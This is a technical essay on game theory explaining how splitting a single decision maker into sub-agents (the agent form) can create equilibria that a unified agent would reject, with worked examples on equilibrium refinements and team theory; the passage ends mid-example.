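# When splitting one decision maker into sub-agents changes what it chooses

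## One decision maker modelled as several

Game theorists can model a decision maker that acts at more than one point either as a unified agent, which chooses its whole strategy at once, or as a group of sub-agents, each of which controls one decision and takes the behaviour of the others as given. The two models can lead to different choices even though the sub-agents all have the original decision maker's goal. Sub-agents can settle on a combination of choices that none of them would change alone but that a unified agent with the same options would reject.

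The question matters outside game theory because many decision makers act through parts that don't share all their information. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions teams with a common goal and little chance to communicate, distributed systems that must act at one site before news arrives from another, and programs that run as several copies, none of which knows what another has just learned. A program that divides a task among several calls to a language model is another example.

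### Trees and information sets

A decision tree is a diagram of everything that can happen, starting from a single node called the root. At each node, either the decision maker picks an action or chance determines one with known probabilities. Each action leads to another node or to an end point, which has a payoff. An information set is a group of nodes that the decision maker cannot tell apart when it acts. All the nodes in the group must offer the same actions, since otherwise the decision maker could tell them apart by which actions were available.

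A tree can also represent simultaneous choices. The modeller draws one choice below the other and puts all the lower nodes into one information set, so that whoever acts there doesn't know the choice above. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) draw two agents, Alice and Bob, this way in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, and leave open whether they belong to one player or two. The example used from here on can be drawn the same way. Two sub-agents act at once, and each chooses A or B. The shared payoff is 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ.

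| | Sub-agent 2 chooses A | Sub-agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| Sub-agent 1 chooses B | 0 | 1 |

### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy assigns one action to every information set, so the example has four pure strategies, AA, AB, BA and BB, with sub-agent 1's action first. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The decision maker draws one pure strategy at random before play begins and follows it at every information set. A behaviour strategy has a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set, and the decision maker makes a separate draw at each one. In every case, the expected payoff is the sum, over all end points of the tree, of the probability of reaching each end point times the payoff there.

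The expected payoff can depend on whether the decision maker randomises once or each sub-agent randomises separately. Suppose the decision maker tosses a fair coin once and plays AA on heads and BB on tails. The expected payoff is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. If each sub-agent tosses its own coin, the choices match only half the time, and the expected payoff falls to ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 0.75. No behaviour strategy can reproduce the single toss's even split between AA and BB, because the sub-agents would be randomising independently.

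Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that this difference disappears under perfect recall, where the decision maker remembers everything it has known and done at every information set. For every mixed strategy there is then a behaviour strategy that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability. Heymann and colleagues prove this equivalence for continuous ranges of actions, and also prove that the equivalence implies perfect recall. A single decision maker that makes both choices in the example lacks perfect recall, because at the lower information set it no longer knows what it did at the upper one.

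Tewolde and colleagues allow only behaviour strategies in such games, arguing that a common draw would amount to a form of memory. In their forgetful penalty shoot-out, the shooter picks left or right twice, has forgotten the first pick by the time of the second, and can score only if the two match. The shooter must make the picks match while keeping the goalkeeper from predicting them. This is possible with one draw over whole strategies but not with two independent draws, and the game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. When the decision maker faces only chance, however, losing the common draw is harmless, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average over pure strategies and cannot exceed the payoff of the best one.

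### The normal form and the agent form

In the normal form of a game, each original player picks a complete strategy in one move. With a single decision maker, the normal form is just a list of strategies and their payoffs. In the example, the list is AA 2, AB 0, BA 0, BB 1, and the unified agent picks AA. The agent form (in full, the agent normal form) assigns each information set to a separate sub-agent and gives every sub-agent the original player's payoff. It arranges the same four payoffs in the two-by-two table above. The two forms differ only in which changes a chooser can make. The unified agent can move from any cell to any other, but sub-agent 1 can only move within a column and sub-agent 2 only within a row, so neither can move diagonally from BB to AA.

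An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the normal form of a one-player problem, this definition gives the unified optimum, the best strategy judged before anything happens. In the agent form, it gives the sub-agent equilibria. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, call this way of modelling a forgetful player the multiselves approach. In team theory, a sub-agent equilibrium is called a person-by-person optimum. The sub-agents have no conflict of interest. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form*, describes their goal as "aligned exactly" with the player's.

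Kuhn's 1953 paper, *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*, already has one agent per information set. According to Heymann and colleagues, Kuhn introduced the agents only to "personalize the interpretation" and did not rely on them for anything central. Selten gave them a substantive role in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975), where he wanted to exclude equilibria that rely on senseless behaviour in parts of the tree that play never reaches. Such faults do not show in the normal form, so his abstract proposes the agent normal form as "a more adequate representation of games with perfect recall".

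The restriction to perfect recall was deliberate. According to Etessami, Selten held that a game without perfect recall is a misspecified model. The A and B example would be misspecified in this sense if the pair were treated as a single player. The obvious fix is to model them as two players with a common payoff, which the agent form already does. Tewolde and colleagues think the general objection to imperfect recall is mistaken for artificial agents, because designers have reasons to build in forgetting. Poker programs discard unimportant parts of the past to keep the computation manageable, and a driving assistant may have to judge the driver's skill without being allowed to store data about the driver.

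### An equilibrium that a unified agent would reject

Suppose both sub-agents choose B. Each gets 1 by staying with B and 0 by switching to A alone, so BB is a sub-agent equilibrium. The unified agent would never choose BB, because it chooses between pairs of actions and AA gives 2.

Game theorists often discard a dubious equilibrium by showing that it depends on nobody ever making a mistake. Ganzfried (2022) describes the standard test in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*. Every action must have at least some small positive probability, called a tremble, and an equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria under this requirement as the required probabilities shrink to zero. BB passes. If sub-agent 2 means to play B but plays A with probability ε, then sub-agent 1 expects a payoff of 2ε from A and 1 − ε from B, so B remains better as long as ε is below one third. Trembles are good at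 exposing bad behaviour at information sets that play would otherwise not reach, but in this example play always reaches both.

The expected payoff as a function of the probabilities gives a fuller picture. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two sub-agents choose A. Then

U(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

At BB both probabilities are 0, and raising either one alone lowers U. Raising both together also lowers it at first. Along the line p = q the payoff is 1 − 2p + 3p², which falls from 1 to ⅔ at p = ⅓ and does not get back to 1 until p = ⅔, so improving on BB takes a large increase in both probabilities. The low point on this line is also a sub-agent equilibrium, the worst of the three. When each sub-agent chooses A with probability ⅓, the other gets ⅔ from either action, so neither can gain by changing.

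How far an equilibrium of this sort can fall short of the best payoff depends on the payoffs in the problem. If the 2 were a million, BB would still be an equilibrium, with one millionth of the best payoff. Berker and colleagues give a condition that limits the loss. It compares any starting strategy with a fixed reference strategy. Each sub-agent in turn switches to its part of the reference while the others keep to the starting strategy, and the resulting payoffs are averaged. If there are numbers λ and μ such that, for every starting strategy, this average is at least λ times the best payoff minus μ times the starting payoff, then every sub-agent equilibrium earns at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best payoff. This follows because no single switch raises the payoff at an equilibrium, so the equilibrium payoff is at least as large as the average. In the example, with AA as the reference, the average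 is p + q, and the condition holds with λ = ½ and μ = 1. That guarantees a quarter of 2, or 0.5, while the worst equilibrium actually earns ⅔.

Experiments support the intuition that no sensible pair of people would play BB. The example is a coordination game called Hi-Lo, and Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, cite experiments in which virtually all players choose the better option. But they deny that separate best-reply reasoning can explain this. Choosing A is best only for a player who has reason to expect A from the other, and the other is in the same position. A player can't justify A by treating the other's choice as a coin toss, which makes A worth 1 and B worth ½. If that argument were sound, the other player would follow it too and choose A for certain, so the coin-toss assumption would be false. It doesn't help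 if each player cares about the other's payoff, because the two payoffs are equal in every cell and any weighted average of them leaves the table unchanged.

Gold and Colman's solution is team reasoning, in which each player asks what combination would be best for the group and then does its part. The players then choose as a single agent would, but this works only if they know that they all reason this way. Sub-agents in the agent form have no such assurance. That doesn't mean they will end at BB, because the definition of equilibrium only requires that no sub-agent can gain by changing its choice alone. It doesn't specify how sub-agents reach an equilibrium.

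### Why every unified optimum is a sub-agent equilibrium

AA is both the unified optimum and a sub-agent equilibrium, and in general every unified optimum is a sub-agent equilibrium. Let b* be a unified optimum, so that U(b*) ≥ U(b) for every behaviour strategy b. If any one sub-agent changes its part of b* while the others keep theirs, the result is still a behaviour strategy that the unified agent could have chosen, so its payoff is at most U(b*). Since every sub-agent's payoff is U, none can gain by changing its part alone, and b* is a sub-agent equilibrium.

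A sub-agent equilibrium is not always an optimum, as BB shows. A strategy is a sub-agent equilibrium if it does at least as well as every strategy that differs from it at only one information set, so a strategy that differs at several may still do better.

A single decision maker with a finite tree always has an optimum because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, finding one means maximising a polynomial over a closed and bounded set. At least one good sub-agent equilibrium therefore exists too. Berker and colleagues also conclude that the best sub-agent equilibrium gives exactly the same payoff as the unified optimum. Their result covers absentmindedness, where the same information set can come up more than once in a single run.

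### Four things that a split may change

Splitting a decision maker into parts can change four things: which part controls each choice, what information each part has, whether a part can tell where it is, and what objective each part is trained on. Splitting up real work often changes several of these at once, so a drop in performance after a split is not by itself evidence of a bad equilibrium.

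The agent form describes a change in control alone. Every behaviour strategy of the unified agent corresponds to a combination of sub-agent strategies with the same payoff, and vice versa, so the best achievable payoff does not change. Any harm comes from extra equilibria such as BB.

Taking knowledge away from one part of a decision maker can lower the best payoff the whole can achieve. In an example from Berker and colleagues, chance picks one of n equally likely actions, and a player called Dory must copy it twice to earn 1. Dory sees the pick before the first copy but has forgotten it by the second. With full memory she can always earn 1, but with this forgetting no strategy earns more than 1/n on average. The example depends on the chance move, because Berker and colleagues prove that forgetting doesn't lower the best payoff in a one-player game with no chance moves and no absentmindedness.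 In such a game the player can settle every action in advance and has nothing to learn along the way.

A part that cannot tell where it is faces a different obstacle, because it must use the same rule at every visit. Suppose the payoff is 1 for going left and then right, and 0 for anything else. A decision maker who knows which step it is at can earn 1, but one who does not know must go left with the same probability p at both steps, so its expected payoff is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼.

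In the agent form, each sub-agent has the original payoff by definition. Someone who trains the sub-agents separately has to give each one a reward, and the rewards may differ. For example, if sub-agent 2 gets a private bonus of 3 whenever it chooses B, it earns at least 3 from B and at most 2 from A. It therefore chooses B whatever sub-agent 1 does, and sub-agent 1's best reply is also B. BB becomes the only equilibrium, and the original decision maker's best equilibrium payoff drops from 2 to 1.

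## Sequential steps with full memory

The bad equilibrium BB depends on sub-agent 2 acting without knowing what sub-agent 1 chose. If sub-agent 2 saw that choice and matched it, A would lead to a payoff of 2 and B to a payoff of 1, so sub-agent 1 would choose A. In general, dividing a sequence of choices among sub-agents does no harm if the decision maker has perfect recall and every sub-agent picks a best action at the point where it acts, including points that play never reaches. Game theorists call this result the one-shot deviation principle.

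### The one-shot deviation principle

A one-shot deviation from a strategy b changes what the decision maker does at one information set and leaves the rest of b alone. Suppose the tree is finite, the decision maker has perfect recall, and no one-shot deviation raises the expected payoff from its information set onward. Then, by the one-shot deviation principle, b is a unified optimum, meaning that no other strategy earns more, however many steps it changes.

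Any other strategy c can be changed into b, one action at a time, without lowering its payoff. Start at a last information set where the two differ, so that c agrees with b at everything that can come afterwards. Changing c's action there to b's cannot lower c's payoff, because c follows b for the rest of the run and, by assumption, b's action is best in that situation. Repeating this at a last remaining difference turns c into b after finitely many changes, so b's payoff is at least as high as c's.

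The proof needs perfect recall for two reasons. First, it puts the information sets in a definite order, so there is always a last difference. Second, it makes the odds at an information set independent of the decision maker's own earlier choices. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) relies on this fact in its proofs. Suppose chance makes conditions good with probability ¾, and the decision maker, without seeing the conditions, continues with probability g. The two nodes at its next information set then have probabilities ¾g and ¼g. Dividing by their sum gives ¾ and ¼, whatever g is. In the A and B example, by contrast, the lower information set has one node after A and one after B, so the odds there are the other sub-agent's choice probabilities, and the best action changes with them.

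The same reasoning gives a method for finding the optimum, which is to start at the last choices, pick the best action at each, replace the choice with that action's value, and work back to the root. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe backward induction in games as the many-player version of this method, which Richard Bellman had named dynamic programming. Etessami notes that the method solves one-player problems with perfect recall in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. Without perfect recall, even one-player problems are NP-hard, because they can encode logical puzzles that nobody has a fast general method for solving.

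Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) conclude in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that a player with perfect recall reaches the same outcome whether it can revise its whole plan or, like a sub-agent, only its current action. This holds even though a player who must take its later actions as given seems much weaker.

### Steps that play never reaches

The principle requires a best action at every information set, but an ordinary sub-agent equilibrium does not. Suppose sub-agent 1 chooses either Go or Stop, which ends the run with a payoff of 1. After Go, sub-agent 2 chooses either L, with a payoff of 0, or R, with a payoff of 2. The unified agent chooses Go and then R.

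Suppose sub-agent 1 chooses Stop and sub-agent 2 would choose L if it had to act. Sub-agent 1 would lower the payoff from 1 to 0 by switching to Go, and sub-agent 2 would not change the payoff by switching to R, because the run ends before its turn. Neither gains by changing alone, so Stop with L is a sub-agent equilibrium. If g is the probability of Go and r the probability of R, the expected payoff is 1 − g + 2gr. When g = 0, r does not affect the payoff, and sub-agent 1 has no reason to leave Stop as long as r is at most ½. The problem therefore has an equilibrium worth 1 for every r from 0 to ½, in addition to the one worth 2.

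Hillas and Kohlberg credit Reinhard Selten with noticing, in 1965, that two unreasonable expectations can each make the other look reasonable. Here, L doesn't lower the payoff only because sub-agent 1 chooses Stop, and Stop is best only because sub-agent 2 would choose L. Trembles, which are small chances of a mistake, rule out this pair of choices, though they did not rule out BB. If sub-agent 1 chooses Go by mistake with probability ε, sub-agent 2 raises the expected payoff by 2ε by switching from L to R. Sub-agent 2 therefore chooses R, which makes Go the better choice for sub-agent 1.

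Working software has produced poor choices at unreached steps. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, cite an observation Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer made in 1997 with their game-solving program GALA. Suppose a player is guaranteed to win $1 against a perfect opponent, but the opponent blunders so badly that the player could take $10,000 at once. An equilibrium strategy may still settle for the $1, because the definition of equilibrium does not require good play in positions that a perfect opponent would never allow.

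### How better memory can add a bad equilibrium

Restoring a forgetful agent's memory creates new information sets, and play may never reach some of them. Berker and colleagues give an example in which the added memory creates an equilibrium worth almost nothing. The agent chooses L or R twice. The payoff is 1 for L followed by L, a tiny amount ε for R followed by L, and 0 for anything else. If the agent forgets its first choice, it has a single information set for the second, and L is better there whatever came before. The second sub-agent therefore chooses L, so the first does too, and the only equilibrium earns 1.

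With perfect recall, the second choice has two information sets, one after an opening L and one after an opening R, and each has its own sub-agent. Consider the strategy that opens with R and then plays L, but would play R after an opening L. It earns ε. The opening sub-agent cannot gain by switching to L, because R would follow and the payoff would be 0. The sub-agent assigned to the choice after L never acts, so its choice doesn't affect the payoff. The sub-agent that acts after R is already choosing its best action. The strategy is therefore a sub-agent equilibrium, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

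This equilibrium could not arise when the player forgot its earlier steps, because one sub-agent handled both histories and play always reached it. The best strategy is to choose L both times, with or without memory. Berker and colleagues call the new equilibrium a pathology, since a player that isn't split into sub-agents could always ignore what it remembers.

The remedy is a stricter definition of equilibrium, called a refinement. Lambert and colleagues defined one for causal equilibria, where a deviation changes a single visit to an information set, and Berker and colleagues added one for evidential equilibria, where a deviation changes every visit. With perfect recall, a run never visits the same information set twice, so the two kinds of equilibrium are the same here.

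Berker and colleagues' test uses a sequence of strategies that give every action a positive probability and that approach the strategy in question. For every information set and every possible change of behaviour there, the test divides the resulting gain in expected payoff by the probability of reaching the information set. To pass, the strategy must have any positive result shrink to zero along the sequence. In the example, if the opening sub-agent chooses L with a small probability δ, replying to L with L instead of R adds δ to the expected payoff. That gain vanishes as δ shrinks, but dividing it by δ always gives 1, so the bad strategy fails.

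An equilibrium also passes if some other strategy reaches every node with the same probabilities and meets the condition. This is allowed because an optimal strategy may include a foolish action at a node it never reaches without doing any worse. The bad equilibrium still fails, because if the reply to L were L, the opening sub-agent could gain almost 1 by opening with L.

For a single decision maker with perfect recall, only strategies that earn the optimal payoff pass either refinement. This guarantee requires full memory. Berker and colleagues also give a one-player problem in which a partial improvement in memory adds a worse equilibrium that passes their test. When memory is only partly restored, sub-agents may still have to guess one another's choices, as in the A and B example.

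### Distrust of later selves

People can get stuck in a version of Stop with L. Someone may work late every night because they don't expect tomorrow's self to make good use of an early start. They may be right, and each late night may be sensible given that, but they would do better with a different routine.

An agent with full memory acts once per period, forever. Its self in each period is a sub-agent, and all the sub-agents want to maximize the same total reward over time, in which each period's reward counts δ times as much as the previous period's. In each period, the available actions give a reward of 0, 1 or 2. Suppose every sub-agent chooses the action with reward 1 if all earlier sub-agents did, and otherwise chooses the action with reward 0.

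If every self follows the rule, the total is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). A self that takes 2 instead gets nothing afterwards, so its total is 2. No self gains by breaking the rule, then, when δ is at least ½. With δ = 0.9, following the rule gives 10, departing once gives 2, and choosing 2 in every period would give 20, so the selves get only half of what they could have even though they predict one another perfectly.

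The punishment supports the pattern only because no self ever has to carry it out, so the pattern fails if choices must also be best replies at unreached steps. Under the rule, every self after a departure chooses 0. A self in that position expects its successors to choose 0 whatever it does, so it gets 0 by following the rule and 2 by taking the action worth 2.

A more elaborate system of punishments would also fail. The proof of the one-shot deviation principle works back from a last step, which doesn't exist here, but a different argument reaches the same conclusion. Suppose a rule prescribes a best reply after every possible history, and let m be the lowest total that any self can expect under it. Any self could choose 2 and would then get at least 2 + δm. Since every self is choosing a best reply, m ≥ 2 + δm, which gives m ≥ 2/(1 − δ). This is the maximum total, which comes from choosing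 2 forever, so every self must get it.

A definition that excludes punishments that hurt the punisher may exclude too much when there are other players, because people and institutions do carry out such punishments, and a reputation for punishing can change what others do. This objection has little force when there is only one agent. If the agent could bind its later selves to a punishment, it could just as well bind them to choosing 2.

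The result depends on the selves sharing a goal. Many animals, including people, discount the future in a way that reverses their preferences as a date approaches. Today's self may want tomorrow's self to get up early, while tomorrow's self wants to sleep in. Because their goals differ, best replies at every step may not produce the plan that today's self would choose.

### Allowing for errors at later steps

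Trembles remove bad equilibria at unreached steps, but they also raise the question of whose errors a sub-agent should allow for. If the payoff of Stop changes to 2 while L stays at 0 and R at 2, a decision maker that is certain to choose R after Go is indifferent between Stop and Go. But if sub-agent 1 expects sub-agent 2 to choose L by mistake with any probability ε > 0, it values Go at 2(1 − ε) and strictly prefers Stop.

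Hillas and Kohlberg use a tie of this kind to show that separate coin tosses, which halved the payoff in the A and B example, can lower the payoff even with full memory. Stop with L and Go with R both earn 2. If each sub-agent tosses its own coin to choose between these plans, they choose Go followed by L a quarter of the time, and the expected payoff falls to 1.5.

Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, uses the tremble test that BB passed. Errors are possible at every information set, including those of the same player, and some can be more likely than others. Each sub-agent therefore treats errors by its fellow sub-agents like errors by anyone else, so this is a definition for the agent form. Etessami points out that a game with perfect recall has exactly the same perfect equilibria as its agent form, though their ordinary equilibria may differ. For example, when Stop yields 1, Stop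 with L is an equilibrium of the agent form but not of the original one-player problem.

Game theorists can apply the same test to the normal form, where players may err in choosing a complete strategy but not in carrying it out. In a one-player problem nobody else can err, so every optimal strategy passes. When the payoff from Stop is 2, this includes Stop with L.

Eric van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984. At each information set, the player must choose a best action, assuming that the others may err but that it will not err itself from then on. *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006) describes the change from Selten's definition as "excluding a player's anticipation of his own trembles". The definition still excludes L, because the player must have a good action ready for any point that it could reach only through its own earlier error.

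| Definition | Whose later errors a player allows for | What passes when Stop pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect in the agent form | Everyone's, including its own | Stop with R |
| Perfect in the normal form | Other players' | Stop with R, Go with R, Stop with L |
| Quasi-perfect | Other players', with a best action required at every step | Stop with R, Go with R |

Miltersen and Sørensen found a way to impose errors that leads to quasi-perfect equilibria. Selten's trembles give every action a minimum probability ε, so anyone who chooses Go has at least an ε chance of then choosing L. Miltersen and Sørensen instead set a minimum probability for each sequence of a player's own actions, which is ε for one action, ε² for two, and so on. Go followed by L must have a probability of at least ε². A player who always chooses Go can satisfy this by choosing L with probability ε², while one who chooses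 Go with probability ε must choose L with probability ε. The expected loss is 2ε² either way, so the player has no reason to avoid Go. Miltersen and Sørensen use this method to compute quasi-perfect equilibria of two-player games, in polynomial time when one player's gain is the other's loss.

Blume and Meier cite proofs that if payoffs are drawn at random for any given tree, perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium select the same strategies with probability one. But payoffs attached to outcomes are not drawn at random. Two routes to the same outcome always have the same payoff, so ties like the one between Stop and Go are common.

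### When the two forms recommend different choices

Blume and Meier give a simple game in which a player may give up control of a decision because it expects to make errors later. Player 1 can keep control or hand it to player 2. Whoever has control picks one of two options, and both players get 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the agent form, player 1 may hand over control because it expects its own later sub-agent to err more often than player 2. This is a perfect equilibrium, even though handing over control is a weakly dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Player 1 could keep control and pick the right option, which earns 1 whatever player 2 would have done.

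This game also has a perfect equilibrium without the dominated strategy, but *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens 1995) gives a two-player game where every perfect equilibrium of the agent form involves a dominated strategy. Hillas and Kohlberg describe it as a vote between two people who agree on what a good decision would be and must choose who makes it. If both name the same person, that person decides. If each names the other, the good decision takes effect automatically. If each names themselves, a fair coin toss determines who decides, and that person doesn't learn whether the coin or the other's vote selected them. A good decision gives both players 10. After a bad one, the person who made it gets 0 and the other gets 1, because making the mistake oneself feels slightly worse.

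Suppose player 1 makes the bad decision by mistake with probability e₁ and player 2 with probability e₂. Player 1 then expects 10 − 10e₁ from deciding and 10 − 9e₂ from letting player 2 decide. If player 2 has voted for player 2, player 1 can vote the same way, so that player 2 decides for certain, or vote for player 1, which leads to the coin toss. If player 2 has voted for player 1, player 1 gets 10 from the automatic good decision by voting for player 2, and expects 10 − 10e₁ by voting for player 1. Voting for player 2 is therefore better for player 1 in both cases whenever 10e₁ exceeds 9e₂.

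One of the two players must be at least as error-prone as the other, and the condition holds for that player. So in every perfect equilibrium of the agent form, at least one player votes for the other with certainty. A player who rules out its own errors (e₁ = 0) reaches the opposite conclusion. Voting for itself is better if the other player also votes for itself, and no worse otherwise. In the only equilibrium without dominated strategies, both players vote for themselves and decide well. In a two-player game, the equilibria without dominated strategies are exactly the perfect equilibria of the normal form, so the agent form and the normal form have no perfect equilibrium in common.

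Mertens concluded that quasi-perfect equilibrium may be the better concept and, in a passage Blume and Meier quote, called it "far superior to the original unqualified perfection". Blume and Meier are less satisfied, because quasi-perfect equilibrium allows Go in the tied example. They ask why a player should risk a mistake, however unlikely, when it could have its best payoff at once. They propose a compromise in which players allow for their own errors but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's. Formally, they let the probability of a player's own errors go to zero first and that of other players' errors afterwards. Under this definition, player 1 keeps control in the hand-over game and the single player chooses Stop in the tied example. No equilibrium that meets it is weakly dominated in either form.

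As long as errors are only imagined, this affects how people vote but not what they receive, because everyone gets 10 as the error probabilities go to zero. But if both players actually err 1 percent of the time, voting for themselves leads to the coin toss and an expected payoff of 9.905 each, while voting for each other gives them the full 10, since nobody has to decide. The agent form's solution is then better, even though it involves a strategy that is dominated in the normal form.

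### Splitting one choice into two

Even redescribing a single choice can change which equilibria pass. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) argue in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* that it should not. They list invariance to such redescriptions as one of three conditions that a stable equilibrium seems to need, along with backward induction and the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate the problem using a game with the payoffs below. Player 1 can stay out, go in by route X, or go in by route Y. If player 1 stays out, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 5. If player 1 goes in, player 2 chooses left or right without seeing the route.

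| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes route X | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 takes route Y | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose player 1 chooses once among staying out, X and Y. Staying out can then be an equilibrium even if players must choose best replies at every information set. Player 2 does not expect to act and may believe that, if it did, player 1 took Y by mistake. Player 2's best reply to Y is left, and if player 2 would play left, player 1 does better by staying out than by choosing X or Y.

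The same choice can be split into two binary ones, so that player 1 first decides whether to go in and then picks a route. At the second step, X beats Y whatever player 2 does, since 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2, so player 1's best reply there must be X. Player 2 can work this out and chooses right, which makes going in worth 4, so player 1 no longer stays out. The split adds an information set at which player 1 must compare X with Y directly. Player 1 doesn't have to make that comparison in the three-way choice, because staying out beats both routes. Here the split helps player 1 and lowers player 2's payoff by four, so splitting doesn't always hurt the player who is split.

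A single player's own trembles can cause the same problem. If the tied example is a single choice among Stop, Go with R and Go with L, the player is indifferent between the two options worth 2. If the choice is split into two steps, Selten's definition selects Stop, because Go now exposes the player to another possible error at the second step.

Some equilibria survive any division into steps. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, requires that mistakes that lose a player more payoff be much less likely than mistakes that lose less. Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of the normal form is quasi-perfect in every tree with that normal form. The equilibrium in which player 1 stays out is not proper. If player 1 expects player 2 to choose left, Y gives player 1 a lower payoff than X does, so Y must be a much less likely mistake than X. Player 2 should then expect X and choose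 right.

Hillas and Kohlberg also show that dividing a player into two groups of sub-agents never affects the outcome if at most one group can act in a single run, whatever anyone does. For example, one part of an office might handle every case that arrives in French and another every case in English. Stop and Go do not meet this condition, because both sub-agents act in any run that includes Go. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) keeps backward induction and invariance as axioms. It requires a solution to be a connected set of equilibria that includes one equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium. The solution has to be a set because, as Hillas and Kohlberg show, no rule that always selects a single equilibrium can satisfy both axioms.

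### When later steps really do err

Game theorists disagree about whether errors belong in the definition of rational play. Robert Aumann held that true rationality requires some "noise", since players must regard one another as slightly irrational. Hillas and Kohlberg prefer to analyse games without errors and to add any known error to the game tree as a chance move. They consider this approach more general because it can handle errors of any size.

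Their approach seems right for a decision maker whose later steps have a known error rate. Suppose sub-agent 2 intends R but ends up with L a fraction e of the time. Go is then worth 2(1 − e). If Stop pays 1, Go is better as long as e is below one half. If Stop pays 2, Stop is better for any positive e. A unified agent that knows e faces the same chance move and makes the same choices, so the split does not cause this caution. A decision maker that ignored its own errors, as in quasi-perfect equilibrium, would get the payoffs wrong.

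The mistake becomes serious in long sequences. If twenty steps must all go right and each fails independently 2 percent of the time, the plan succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If success is worth 2 and failure 0, the plan's expected value is about 1.34. A decision maker that trusts itself completely would value the plan at 2 and choose it over a guaranteed 1.5.

Blume and Meier's compromise fits someone who directly controls their own later actions but knows much less about other people's. They suggest that it could also describe members of a group who trust each other more than outsiders, or people who act for a larger organisation. It fits badly when separate parts, each as unreliable as anyone else, carry out the later steps. Whether colleagues make fewer errors than strangers is an empirical question.

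Selten's trembles are also independent from one information set to the next, but real errors may share a cause. Several critics of backward induction, including Philip Reny, have similarly argued that if play reaches a step that rational players would have avoided, someone has acted irrationally, and the player at that step has less reason to expect rational behaviour later. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of being reliable, with a 1 percent error rate at each step, and a 10 percent chance of being unreliable, with a 20 percent error rate. At the start, the expected error rate is about 3 percent. After one observed error, the probability that the system is unreliable rises from 10 to 69 percent, and the expected error rate for the next step rises to about 14 percent. A sub-agent in the middle of a sequence might then sensibly choose the safe option even though the original plan was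 to go on.

Ganzfried treats an observed error more charitably. In his observable perfect equilibrium, a player allows for errors that could explain what it has seen and otherwise assumes the opponent is playing as rationally as possible. This is reasonable if the mistake was an isolated slip, but if its cause is still present, the player will trust the opponent too much.

A sub-agent can misjudge its successor's error rate, and experience can correct the mistake only if the successor gets to act. Suppose Stop yields 1. If sub-agent 1 trusts sub-agent 2 too much, it chooses Go and sees the failures. If it wrongly believes that sub-agent 2 errs more than half the time, it chooses Stop, so sub-agent 2 never acts and sub-agent 1 gets no evidence that it was wrong.

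## Parallel sub-agents with a common goal

Unlike sub-agents that act in sequence with full memory, sub-agents that work in parallel cannot respond to what the others did, and they often see different things. Economists have studied this arrangement since the 1950s as team theory, and they found another condition, on the shape of the cost function, under which splitting does no harm.

### Teams and person-by-person optima

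Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Jacob Marschak introduced the idea in 1955. For example, the branches of a bakery chain are a team if each decides how much to bake after seeing only its own orders and all of them care about the chain's total profit.

The state of the world is random. Member i of the team observes a signal that depends on the state, and its rule turns the signal into an action. The cost depends on the state and on everyone's actions, and the team wants the lowest expected cost. Most of this literature uses costs instead of payoffs, so a negative cost is a gain.

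*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) defines a team optimum as a combination of rules with the lowest expected cost. A person-by-person optimum is a sub-agent equilibrium, meaning that no member can lower the expected cost by changing only its own rule. The agent form would assign a separate sub-agent to each signal a member might see. That makes no difference here, because a member sees only one signal in any run and can choose the best action for each signal separately.

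A team is static if no member's action affects what another member observes. Otherwise it is dynamic.

### Radner's theorem

Roy Radner proved in 1962 that in some static teams every person-by-person optimum is also a team optimum. Ui (2008) restates the conditions in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*. Actions are numbers that members can vary continuously. In every state, the cost is a differentiable and convex function of all the actions together, where convex means that the average of two combinations of actions never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. The expected cost must have a lower bound and stay finite when members change their rules slightly. If the cost is strictly convex, so that the average of two different combinations always has a strictly lower cost than the average of their costs, there is only one person-by-person optimum.

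In a static team, the members' rules don't affect the probabilities of the signals. Averaging two combinations of rules therefore averages the actions in every state, and the expected cost is a convex function of the rules. At a person-by-person optimum, a small change to one member's rule has no first-order effect on the expected cost. Because the cost is smooth, the first-order effect of changing several rules together is the sum of their separate effects, which is also zero. The tangent at this point is therefore flat in every direction, and since a convex function never falls below its tangent, no other combination of rules has a lower expected cost.

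Each condition matters. Suppose there is no uncertainty and the cost is

(a₁ − 1)² + (a₂ − 1)² + 3|a₁ − a₂|.

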